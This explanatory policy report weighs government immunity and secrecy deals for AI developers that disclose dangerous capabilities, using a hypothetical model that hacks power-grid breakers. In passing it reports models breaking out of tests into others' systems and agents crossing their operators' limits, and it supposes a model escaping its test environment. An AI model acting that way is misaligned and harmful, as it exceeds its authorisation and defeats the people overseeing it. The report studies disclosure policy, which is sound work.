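# Government immunity and secrecy for AI developers that disclose dangerous capabilities

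## What does each side give and get in such a deal?

Developers of advanced AI test whether their models could help someone build a weapon, break into computer networks or escape human control. Governments want the results, and some have offered or considered offering developers protection from lawsuits and penalties, or a promise to keep the results secret, in return. The issue became pressing in the United States in 2026, after OpenAI and other companies disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into other people's systems. On 4 October the White House announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton considers how companies report incidents one of the task force's central priorities.

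### A model that can break into power grids

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) is testing an unreleased model. Its testers build a replica of the control system that power companies use to open and close circuit breakers. The model breaks in without human help and takes over the breakers. Many real utilities run the same commercial software as the replica, so the attack would probably work on them too. Nobody has used it on a real grid, and only the developer's staff know about the result.

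Outsiders have little chance of finding out about a dangerous capability that a developer keeps secret. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that most of what they learn about developers' practices is what the developers deliberately disclose, by choice or because a rule requires it. The main exception is information that employees reveal on their own.

The company has several reasons not to report a dangerous capability. A report could become evidence in a lawsuit or prompt a regulator to investigate. Customers might leave, and officials might press the company to delay an expensive release while rivals with similar models carry on. Companies already warn investors about such risks. One corporate disclosure, reproduced in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), lists competitive harm, regulatory action, legal liability and brand damage among the possible results of the company's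 AI work.

A company may also want secrecy for a more public-spirited reason, because an account of how the model got in would show attackers where to look before the utilities had fixed anything. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 allowed for this. They called for publishing tests of dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). This is a reason not to publish the account, but it gives the company no reason to withhold it from the government, provided that the government can keep it secret.

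AI companies have been slow to disclose things their models have already done. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. A company could more easily stay silent about the power-grid result because, unlike a break-in, it has no victim who may notice it.

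The government mainly wants time. AI now finds software flaws faster than many organisations can respond, and testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months, according to a letter to Clayton that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) posted in November. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a reporting system to meet this need. A government office would receive evidence of a dangerous capability and pass it privately to the agencies and companies able to act on it, giving them as long as possible to prepare before the news became public. In one of the paper's worked examples, which is close to the power-grid case, a developer finds a hacking ability before release, and the government and the developer use it to find and close holes in critical infrastructure.

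Officials also have their own decisions to make, such as whether to object to the model's release. *The Closing Window* (2026) warned that, without a view into AI development, officials might not learn of a catastrophically dangerous model until after a company had trained and released it.

The developer could instead go directly to the utilities, and the Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) favours something like this. It objects that a state clearinghouse would invite regulatory capture and give the state a wider view into companies' proprietary systems, and it points to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its Mythos model directly to outside parties for defensive work. The US government has since taken a middle course. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services share the vulnerabilities that AI systems find,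 according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Direct disclosure might well get the breaker software fixed, but it would not tell officials that a model with this ability exists, or that other developers may soon have one.

### Capability findings and incidents

The power-grid result is a capability finding, which is evidence that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not harm has occurred. An incident is an event in which a model caused or nearly caused harm, or acted beyond what it was authorised to do. If the model had left the replica during the test and reached a real utility's network, that would have been an incident, even if no one had lost power.

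Tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would result. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk, which lead to harm only through a chain that includes an attacker, a target and the state of the target's defences. An official who receives the power-grid report still has to find out whether real utilities have protections that the replica lacked. That takes expertise and more information from the developer than a one-page notice would hold.

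American law has so far put more emphasis on reporting incidents than on reporting dangerous capabilities. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess such capabilities. It also gives them 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains in a comparison with American practice. This duty would probably not cover the power-grid result, because nothing has happened yet outside the laboratory.

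An earlier federal rule, President Biden's 2023 executive order, came closer. It required developers of the largest models to report to the government. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* treated it as a mandatory reporting system for capabilities, though one with gaps. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that even while the order was in force, companies never had to run specific evaluations or report that a particular capability had emerged. Both descriptions fit the order, which required companies to report the results of safety tests but let them decide which tests to run. A company that never built the replica would therefore have had nothing to report about power grids.

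Any deal over findings first has to define which capabilities count. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues that if the definition is vague, some companies will report everything to avoid punishment for leaving something out, and others will withhold reports for fear that they fall outside the legal protection.

### What the developer could face

Private damages suits are the broadest exposure. Tort law lets injured people claim compensation, and a developer is negligent if it breaches the duty everyone has to take reasonable care not to harm others. In a few situations courts apply strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took every precaution, but they are slow to extend this to new activities. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) considers it plausible that a developer would be liable for releasing a model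 without reasonable safeguards if a criminal then used it to do damage. It also stresses that the law is unsettled, with hardly any decided cases on general-purpose models.

A tort claim needs an injured person, so nobody can sue over the power-grid result today. But suppose the company releases the model with thin safeguards, and a year later an attacker uses it to black out a city. Families of hospital patients sue. The company would naturally argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, because courts often excuse defendants for a third party's unforeseeable misuse. The test report would badly damage that defence, which is the main legal reason to fear writing such a report, let alone sharing it.

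A court can still order a company that stays silent to hand over the report and other internal documents, but silence makes it less likely that anyone will think to ask for them. People harmed through an AI system often cannot prove its part in the harm, or do not realise that it had one. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) noted that disclosure can help them see the connection and decide whether to sue. (NTIA is a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy.) Disclosure can therefore cost the company money by making lawsuits more likely.

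Regulators can impose penalties even if no victim comes forward. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that some experts think the agency could treat unauthorised hacking by AI agents as such a practice. The power-grid developer would more likely be accused of deception, if it had told customers that the model was safe while keeping the test report secret.

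State enforcement is a separate risk for developers because each state has its own laws and officials to enforce them. An attorney general in California or New York can bring a case without federal permission, and a federal agency's promise does not by itself bind either of them.

Criminal liability is the hardest to establish. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current law for hacks that AI agents commit on their own. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, partly disagreed, arguing that the first company to see such behaviour could plead ignorance, but that no company could after a second or third occurrence. A company commits no crime by breaking into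 its own replica of a utility, but if Kajunju is right about repeated incidents, a detailed test report might also count as knowledge if the model later does the same thing to a real one. This is a guess about untested law, but a company's lawyers would have to consider it.

### What a government can give

Immunity is the largest concession the government can make. It blocks penalties or lawsuits that could otherwise succeed, but it binds only the parties the law names. If Congress gave the power-grid developer immunity from federal fines alone, the families in the blackout and the states could still sue. If the immunity also covered private claims, the families would lose their case no matter how careless the company had been. In either case, anyone who knew the facts could still publish them. Immunity is also politically difficult. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*,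 reported in September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had refused to let the government become a liability shield for AI companies.

A safe harbor is immunity, or a defence in court, that a company gets only if it meets certain conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, promptly discloses and corrects it, and in exchange receives a reduced penalty or none, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. The power-grid developer might qualify by reporting within days, holding the model back and helping utilities repair their systems. The rule binds the prosecutors and injured people it covers only while the developer meets the conditions, so they can still bring a case if they show that it hid the result for six months. When NTIA asked for comments on AI accountability, few respondents discussed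 safe harbors. Some of them doubted that companies should have one for harm their systems cause, while a number supported protection for researchers who test those systems.

A use restriction is narrower. It stops an agency or court from using the report itself as evidence against the company that made it, but the underlying facts can still be proved by other means. The families could sue the power-grid developer, question its engineers and demand the original test logs, though they could not show the jury the company's report to the government.

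Enforcement discretion is an agency's choice not to pursue a violation. It loosely binds the agency that announces it and binds nobody else. The law doesn't change, so other agencies and the states may still enforce it, victims may still sue, and the agency's next head may change course. Geller reported in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the SI Force asked regulators in November 2026 to use such discretion for companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks.

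Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It binds state legislatures and attorneys general but not federal agencies. Because American tort law is mostly state law, a broadly worded preemption clause could defeat the families' suit without mentioning immunity. A preemption law also need not require the company to disclose anything. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout listed preemption among the industry's demands and argued that all of them would detach AI regulation from the law.

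The government's remaining two concessions concern secrecy. A confidential submission is unclassified information that officials must not publish. In the United States this usually means an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which otherwise lets anyone request federal records. The duty falls on the officials who receive the report, so the developer may still publish its own finding, as may an outside researcher who discovers the same weakness. Confidentiality also does not stop a lawsuit, so drafters often pair it with a limit on how the information can be used. For example, a June 2026 amendment on the website of the House Rules Committee (2026) exempts certain submissions to the Attorney General or the FTC from FOIA and allows their use only under a subsection on court injunctions.

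Classification goes much further, since only people with security clearance may see the information and those who disclose it face penalties. In the power-grid case, the restriction might apply to the developer's own engineers, who could then no longer warn a utility whose staff lacked clearance. Plaintiffs can still sue, but classification can prevent them from obtaining the evidence.

A developer that bargains carefully will want some immunity and some secrecy. Secrecy alone would keep the breaker attack from criminals, but the agency that received the report could still fine the company for it. If the developer had only immunity, the details could be open to a FOIA request.

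### An explicit exchange and two looser arrangements

In an explicit exchange, the government states in advance what a company must report and what the company will receive in return. The power-grid developer could read the terms, hand over its result and hold the government to what it promised.

Much current practice is vaguer. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a presidential order that has provided for voluntary federal scrutiny of frontier models before their public release since June 2026. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examines models under voluntary agreements. A company that takes part gives the government access, and the arrangement involves some secrecy because the testers handle commercial and security-sensitive material. The company receives no immunity. If CAISI's testers found the power-grid attack themselves,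 the developer's legal position would be much the same as before, except that the government would now know about the capability.

A company can also earn protection by publishing. For instance, a legislature might grant a defence against certain lawsuits to developers that publish a safety framework and reports on their tests. The public then gets the same information as the government. A duty to publish a framework, like California's, is not such a deal unless the developer gets something in return. Publication also works badly in the power-grid case. The company could safely publish that it tests for attacks on infrastructure, but the utilities need the method that worked, which the company could hardly publish safely.

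Governments rarely offer AI developers explicit protection in exchange for disclosing dangerous capabilities. Most rules that protect those who disclose information cover events that have already happened, such as cyberattacks, or come from industries with no equivalent of an unreleased model with a dangerous skill. Much of the evidence on whether such deals work therefore comes from these settings and applies only partly to the power-grid case.

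## Does immunity make companies report hazards they would otherwise hide?

Immunity can persuade a company to report a hazard, but mainly when the company fears that someone will find it anyway. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard explanation. It models a person who has done something harmful and can either confess and receive a fixed sanction or stay silent. The authorities examine a random share of those who stay silent and impose a larger sanction on anyone they catch.

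Suppose the sanction is 100 and the authorities examine one person in five. A person who stays silent then loses 20 on average, so someone who cares only about the average will report if they would lose 20 or less by doing so. In general, such a person reports when r ≤ p × s, where r is the loss from reporting, p is the chance that the authorities find out anyway, and s is the sanction if they do. Someone who dislikes uncertainty would accept a slightly larger loss from reporting to avoid the risk.

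A developer's position is more complicated, because it may owe both a penalty to the government and damages to victims.

### The power-grid case in numbers

The developer whose unreleased model broke into a replica of a utility's control system could release the model and say nothing about the test. The figures here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If it later comes out that the company knew of the danger, it will pay a penalty of 40 and damages of 60. There is a 20% chance of this, perhaps because an engineer talks or the families in a blackout obtain the test logs. The expected cost of silence is therefore 20% of 100, or 20.

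If the company reports, it is certain to pay the government the penalty of 40. The utilities may fix their breakers in time, but if they don't, the report will help the families win damages. Assuming a 50% chance of damages, they add 30 to the expected cost of reporting, for a total of 70. A company that cares only about money therefore keeps quiet.

Now suppose Congress grants immunity from the penalty to companies that report. Reporting still costs 30, because the families can still sue, so the company stays silent. Congress could add a use restriction, which would keep the report itself from the jury. If that cuts the chance of damages from 50% to 25%, reporting costs 15 and the company reports.

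The government could instead leave the report usable in court and raise the chance of discovering a hidden hazard, for example by testing models itself. If that chance rises to 40%, the expected cost of silence is 40. Reporting with immunity from the penalty costs only 30, so immunity alone is enough to make reporting the better choice.

| Chance of discovery | Protection for a report | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting | What the company does |
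|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20 | 70 | Stays silent |
| 20% | Immunity from the penalty | 20 | 30 | Stays silent |
| 20% | Immunity from the penalty and a use restriction | 20 | 15 | Reports |
| 40% | None | 40 | 70 | Stays silent |
| 40% | Immunity from the penalty | 40 | 30 | Reports |

The use restriction and the higher chance of discovery each lead the company to report the hazard. At the start, the company stayed silent and paid an average of 20 for having created it. The use restriction lowers that average to 15, while the higher chance of discovery raises it to 30.

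This matters because the company decides how careful to be before it knows what its tests will find. Suppose a change to the model's training costs 18 and would stop it from learning to attack breakers. A company that expects to pay 20 for the hazard will make the change, and one that expects to pay 15 will not. If the hazard costs 30 in total, even a precaution that costs 25 is worthwhile. A government that offers only legal protection in exchange for reports may therefore receive more reports but also face more hazards.

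Kaplow and Shavell show that the government can avoid this loss by setting the cost of reporting equal to the expected cost of silence, or just below it. In the example, it could keep a fine of 5 for companies that report. With expected damages of 15, reporting would then cost 20, the same as silence did before, and the company would have as much reason to be careful as before. The government therefore doesn't need to offer complete immunity from the penalty to get companies to report.

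Their main argument for self-reporting is that it saves money, because the authorities don't have to examine people who have confessed. They mention only in a footnote that early notice of something like a toxic spill can also limit the damage. For officials worried about the grid, early notice is probably the main attraction.

The right price is hard to set when companies differ, because the hazards least likely to be discovered require the lowest price, and every other company that reports gets that price too. A rival with a smaller, more loyal test team might face only a 10% chance of discovery. Silence then has an expected cost of 10, so the rival will not report at a price of 15 or 20. The government can get it to report by cutting the price to 10, but then the original developer also pays 10, although it would have reported for 20.

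### Deliberate ignorance and tactical reports

A company can also choose not to test, so that it has nothing to report or hide. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes the same problem in environmental law, where firms can inspect themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but avoid doing so for fear that the findings will count against them.

If the developer never builds the replica, a court might still find it negligent after a blackout for failing to test, but the families would have no test logs to show the jury. If that cuts the chance of paying the full 100 to 10%, not testing has an expected cost of 10, compared with 15 for testing and reporting with both protections in place. The company also saves the price of the replica. Developers have other reasons to test, including the need to know what they are selling, but protecting reports does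 not by itself make them look for hazards. The government would also have to require certain tests or make skipping them expensive.

Other companies may report too much. If a report brings protection, a cautious lawyer will want to report everything, and officials will then have to find the power-grid result among many trivial ones. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that, given the cost of handling reports, it may not be worth asking for reports of harms below some threshold.

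A company may also wait to report until it is about to be caught. Suppose a journalist has the test logs and has called for comment. The chance of discovery is now perhaps 90%, so the company will report in return for almost any discount on its penalty. In Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, the discount should shrink as the evidence against a company grows. If the penalty is 100, a company needs a discount of 80 to report when the chance of discovery is 20%, but only 10 when it is 90%. A flat promise of immunity would give the same discount in both cases.

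### Aviation safety reports

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1975, is probably the best-known program that offers immunity in exchange for reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report unsafe events to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, waives the fine or licence suspension for a violation if it was inadvertent and the person reported it within 10 days. The program does not protect people who report accidents or crimes.

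These conditions address several of the problems above. The 10-day limit gives pilots little time to wait and see whether anyone noticed the violation. Only inadvertent violations qualify, so a pilot cannot plan to break a rule and then escape punishment by filing a report. The FAA can also still record the violation, even when it waives the punishment.

Pilots also have good reason to expect discovery. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, so staying silent is risky and a fairly small reward can be enough to get the pilot to report. A developer with an unreleased model has no equivalent outside monitor.

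Nobody seems to have measured how many of the reports would have stayed hidden without the waiver. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) cites a 2004 finding by Congress's audit agency that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating the system's overall effectiveness. The system shows that people will use a well-designed channel for decades. It is weaker evidence that immunity is the reason, since pilots may also report because they want flying to be safer or trust NASA to keep their names confidential.

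### The EPA's Audit Policy

Researchers know more about the Audit Policy, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1995. The EPA waives or reduces penalties when a facility discloses a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. It also says it will generally not refer the case for criminal prosecution. The facility has 21 days from discovery to report the violation and usually 60 days to correct it.

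To receive the full benefit, a facility must have found the violation through a systematic audit rather than legally required monitoring. It must also disclose the violation before the EPA would probably have found it. The policy excludes repeat violations and any that caused serious harm or may have posed an imminent and substantial danger. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003, according to Toffel and Short.

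Pfaff and Sanchirico compared these disclosures with the violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Self-reported violations were more often failures to file a report and less often illegal emissions. This pattern would appear if companies hid their worst violations, but the policy's exclusions would produce a similar one, because a facility gains little by confessing to a serious violation that does not qualify for penalty relief. Either way, the policy offers little evidence that such relief leads companies to disclose their most dangerous violations.

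Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, built a dataset of the policy's use and found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced inspections or enforcement actions. An earlier version, *Turning Themselves In*, also found more disclosure among larger facilities and those that a narrowly targeted EPA initiative had singled out for scrutiny. Stafford (2006), in *Should You Turn Yourself In*, likewise found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose. These findings fit the idea that companies disclose when they think staying silent is risky.

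The evidence is mixed, however. In a comparison of 551 companies that used the policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 that the EPA had caught in violation, inspections and enforcement actions had no visible effect on which companies disclosed. The choice of comparison group may partly explain the conflicting results, because every company in the second group had already attracted the EPA's attention.

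*Turning Themselves In* also has a result directly relevant to the power-grid example. Some states had given companies immunity for violations they disclosed, and some had created an audit privilege, which keeps a company's internal audit out of court. The paper reports some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure and none that the privilege did.

An audit privilege is similar to a use restriction, so this result should lower confidence that a use restriction would halve a developer's expected damages, or that the developer's lawyers would believe it had. The comparison is imperfect because a privilege may be worth little to a factory that has mislabelled a drum of waste and worries mostly about the regulator's fine, while a developer that fears lawsuits from an entire city might value one more.

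Toffel and Short then studied what facilities did after disclosing violations. In a 2008 working paper, they matched these facilities with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two preceding years. Their sample had 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 688 of which had disclosed. They compared how the two groups changed over time.

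Accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, fell by 20% at the facilities that disclosed, relative to the comparison group. That is about 0.35 fewer releases a year, from an average of 1.7. Inspections of those facilities fell by 17%, although the EPA had not promised fewer inspections as a reward for disclosing.

Almost all of the improvement came from facilities that already had clean records. Their accidental releases fell by 23%, and so did their inspections. Among facilities with recent violations, Toffel and Short found no statistically significant change in either. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011), reports that facilities that disclosed and committed to police themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter enforcement they received appeared justified.

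These careful studies compare facilities that disclosed with facilities that did not, so they cannot show how many disclosures the penalty relief caused, which is what a legislator would want to know about AI. Matching also cannot rule out that the managers who chose to disclose had already decided to clean up. And if regulators inspect companies less often after they disclose, some companies will disclose for that reason. Stafford suggests that facilities may be able to disclose strategically to reduce later enforcement. Contrary to Toffel and Short, she also found signs that the reward was larger for facilities with poor records.

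Regulators disagree about whether disclosing a violation should make a company more or less suspect. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that disclosed a violation. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to treat disclosures as a red flag. A company cannot predict how regulators will react, and immunity from one penalty does not prevent them from becoming more suspicious.

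Surveillance by regulators also seems to do more than threats to make companies keep their promises to police themselves, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, which covers later research by the same two scholars. Short adds that activists can provide some of that surveillance.

### Cartel leniency

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. In August 1993 the US Justice Department rewrote its leniency programme to offer immunity from criminal prosecution to the first cartel member that confesses and cooperates, and to that member's staff. Applications rose more than tenfold, according to the department.

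Leniency for cartels has an advantage that most other programmes lack, because every member knows what the others did and any of them could confess first. Suppose a cartel member would lose 100 if exposed, and the authorities have a 20% chance of catching the cartel on their own. If the member also thinks a partner has a 50% chance of confessing, the chance of exposure rises to 60%, and the expected loss from staying silent rises from 20 to 60. The offer of immunity therefore raises the expected penalty for silence as well as reducing the penalty for confessing, without any extra work by investigators.

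Leniency's effect on cartels is hard to measure because economists can't count the cartels that nobody has found. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, instead used a model of how cartels form and collapse to predict how leniency would change the number discovered. If leniency helps the authorities detect cartels, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also deters companies from forming them, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there would be fewer to find. Miller compared these predictions with every indictment and information report (a formal charge without a grand jury) over a 20-year span. The pattern was consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

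This is the best evidence that immunity can expose hidden wrongdoing without encouraging more of it. But it is indirect, because it depends on the model's assumptions about undetected cartels, and because other changes in enforcement during the 1990s could have affected the count.

Evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. European data from 1990 to 2003 gave no sign that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme, its first, had made collusion harder, although they provide little evidence about an important revision in 2002. In laboratory experiments, leniency generally leads to fewer cartels, but in some experiments the cartels that still form charge higher prices.

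Many applicants also seem to have confessed late. Economists estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90% of applications to the US programme came after the Justice Department had already opened an investigation. A late confession can still be useful, because it supplies evidence and may lead to other cartels. But the timing suggests that much of the pressure to confess came from investigations. If an agency cut its investigations because leniency was bringing in so many cases, the applications might stop too.

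Customers could still sue cartel members that had immunity from penalties, which is the same problem the developer faces in the worked example. American antitrust law normally triples the damages in these suits. In 2004 Congress limited a successful leniency applicant's liability to the actual harm, provided that it helped the plaintiffs. Victims could still be compensated for their losses, but they gave up the extra damages in exchange for the applicant's cooperation as a witness.

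### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers probably weigh the consequences of reporting against those of staying silent, as factory owners and cartel members do. Deadlines are probably useful for AI developers too, as are conditions that deny immunity to companies about to be caught. However, the evidence from factories and cartels is harder to apply to AI developers than this general reasoning.

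Toffel and Short compared hundreds of facilities that disclosed with thousands that didn't. There are too few frontier AI developers for a similar study, so a government would have to judge an AI programme largely by individual cases. Having so few developers would also make reports harder to anonymise. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands by removing a name, but officials and competitors could often guess which developer had written a report about an unusually capable model.

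Hidden hazards might be easier to discover in a small industry. If one company's model can attack circuit breakers, its rivals' models may soon be able to do so too, and the government would learn from one company's report what to look for in the others. A developer that knows this has more reason to report, but the pressure is weaker than in a cartel because a rival can only guess what the developer's tests found and cannot testify about them.

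Catastrophic harm also changes the calculation, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose that a blackout would cause damages of 600 instead of 60, and that the company has only 100. Silence still costs it 20% of 100, or 20. With immunity from the penalty and the use restriction, reporting cost 15 for the smaller blackout, but it costs 25 for this one because the company has a 25% chance of losing everything to the victims. The same protection therefore no longer makes reporting cheaper than silence, and officials don't hear about the hazard they would most want to know about. The aviation system and the Audit Policy offer little guidance here, because both exclude the most serious events.

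The hardest problem is that outsiders may be unable to detect the hazard. If the developer puts the chance of discovery at 5%, silence has an expected cost of 5, while reporting with both protections costs 15. To induce a report with legal protection alone, the government would have to remove nearly all of the expected damages, which would leave most victims with nothing. Even that might fail, because a report can also delay a release or drive away customers, and no immunity covers those losses. Kaplow and Shavell observe that paying people to tell the truth could in theory work even better, but that governments do not do this in practice.

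Making discovery more likely avoids that trade. The developer's employees are one possible source of information, and theory gives some support for encouraging them to report. Angelucci and Han model a company whose employees may break the law. They find that granting amnesty to employees who report their own misconduct can strengthen deterrence, even though it makes the misconduct more tempting. The testers in the power-grid case have done nothing wrong, so they would need protection from retaliation more than amnesty. But the effect on their employer would be similar, since it could no longer count on their silence.

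Publicity can also prompt employees to report hazards. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) studied press releases that the US workplace-safety regulator issued about violations above a certain cutoff. Facilities just above and just below the cutoff were much alike, so comparing them was close to an experiment. After a press release, whistleblower tips at nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15%. Inspections and detected violations then increased, and injuries fell.

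An increase of that size would not be enough in the power-grid case. If it raised the developer's chance of discovery in proportion, that chance would go from 20% to 23%, but immunity from the penalty is enough on its own only once the chance reaches 30%. Far fewer employees also know about any one test at an AI laboratory than can see a missing guardrail in a factory. Independent testing of models would probably have to provide most of the increase in the chance of discovery.

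The government could also punish concealment more heavily than the hazard itself. Suppose that in the original example, a company caught hiding the result pays a penalty of 100 instead of 40. The expected cost of silence is then 20% of 160, or 32. Reporting with immunity from the penalty alone costs 30, so the company reports. This keeps the families' claims intact and gives the company more reason to be careful. It depends on the company being able to pay, and it does little if the chance of discovery is close to zero.

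A legal duty to report may have some effect beyond the threat of punishment. For *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, Friesen and Gangadharan (2012) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants did a production task and could have accidents. Some had to report their accidents, while others could choose whether to. Dishonesty was common in both groups, but people reported more accidents when reporting was compulsory, which Friesen and Gangadharan attribute to a dislike of lying. The effect may be weaker in companies, where a report passes through managers and lawyers before anyone signs it. Still, an executive who must certify that there is nothing to report has to lie to hide the power-grid result, whereas under a voluntary scheme they could simply say nothing.

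## Which existing laws protect a developer's report from publication or use in court?

Several laws in the United States and the European Union would keep a developer's report about a dangerous model from the public. Fewer of them limit how officials or courts may use the report, and almost none protect the developer from liability for the danger it reports.

The laws differ on whether a journalist could obtain the power-grid developer's report, whether a regulator could use it to justify a fine, and whether families affected by a later blackout could show it to a jury.

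### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 to encourage companies to warn each other and the government about hacking. Sharing is voluntary, so the act sets no deadline. A company may share "cyber threat indicators" (technical details of an attack or a weakness) and "defensive measures", such as a way to block the attack. A system at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) receives them and automatically passes them to other federal bodies, including the Commerce and Justice Departments and the office of the director of national intelligence.

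The act's text in the U.S. Code strongly protects an indicator from publication. Officials must withhold it from anyone who requests it under FOIA, and state open-records laws do not apply to it. The company also keeps any trade-secret protection it already had.

Courts must dismiss a lawsuit against a private company for sharing an indicator in accordance with the act. If the power-grid developer warned utilities about the breaker software and the software's maker sued over the warning, the court would have to dismiss the case. But the families in the blackout would be suing because the developer released a dangerous model, and the act does not affect that claim. They could also still demand the developer's own copy of the report.

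Federal agencies may use an indicator only for listed purposes, such as finding security weaknesses, preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. Those crimes include violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. A developer's report about its model's hacking could therefore help prosecutors build a case against the developer.

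A separate clause stops regulators from using an indicator to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement. The clause would not protect a company that had misled customers about a model's safety, because deceiving customers is not lawful. The company would have a better argument that agencies may use indicators only for certain purposes, and that an ordinary consumer-protection case is not one of them. Officials may still draw on indicators when they write new cybersecurity rules.

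To be protected from lawsuits over sharing, the company must also generally use the DHS system when it reports electronically to the federal government. The act makes exceptions for follow-up messages and for regulated companies writing to their own federal regulator. CAISI, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, does not regulate developers, so a developer that emailed its finding to CAISI might lose this protection.

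### Is a dangerous capability a "cyber threat indicator"?

Part of the power-grid report would almost certainly qualify. The definition in the U.S. Code covers information needed to describe a security vulnerability or a method of exploiting one, which includes the flaw in the breaker software and the steps the model took to exploit it. The government's guidance to companies gives the example of a researcher who discovers a way to get into an industrial control system without authorisation.

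The report would also include the fact that an AI model found and used the flaw without human help. A utility can repair its breakers without knowing this, so it is hard to argue that the information is necessary to describe the flaw. The developer's lawyers could cite a catch-all clause that covers "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat". But the law defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm a computer system or its data. An ability that nobody has used against a real system is not obviously an action, and the developer had authorised the test on its own replica.

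The definition is even less likely to cover the model's test scores, the training method that produced the ability, or an estimate of how soon rivals will match that ability. Officials would need this information to decide whether to object to a release. The act therefore gives stronger protection to the part of the report that helps utilities fix their software than to the part that helps the government understand the model.

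If a model escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing it, the method of escape would probably count as a way of defeating a security control, and therefore as an indicator. A finding that a model can help design a pathogen would not be an indicator, because it does not concern the security of a computer system.

The 2015 act dates from a time when the usual problem was an outsider attacking a computer system. Federal guidance published in October 2026 distinguishes such attacks from cases in which an AI agent crosses its operator's limits on its own. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the AI system is the source of the problem in these cases, whereas a computer system or its information is the target in a conventional cyber incident. The act is most useful when an incident is of both kinds.

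A developer could split its report, sending the software flaw and the method of attack through the DHS system and giving CAISI a separate account of the model's abilities under other confidentiality rules. The act would then protect the first document even if a court later held that the second did not qualify.

### Lapses and extensions

Companies have also had to keep checking whether the 2015 act is in force. Congress set it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed after 30 September 2025. On 12 November Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 without changing its other provisions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

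CISA 2015 expired again for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. That extension ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding law then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

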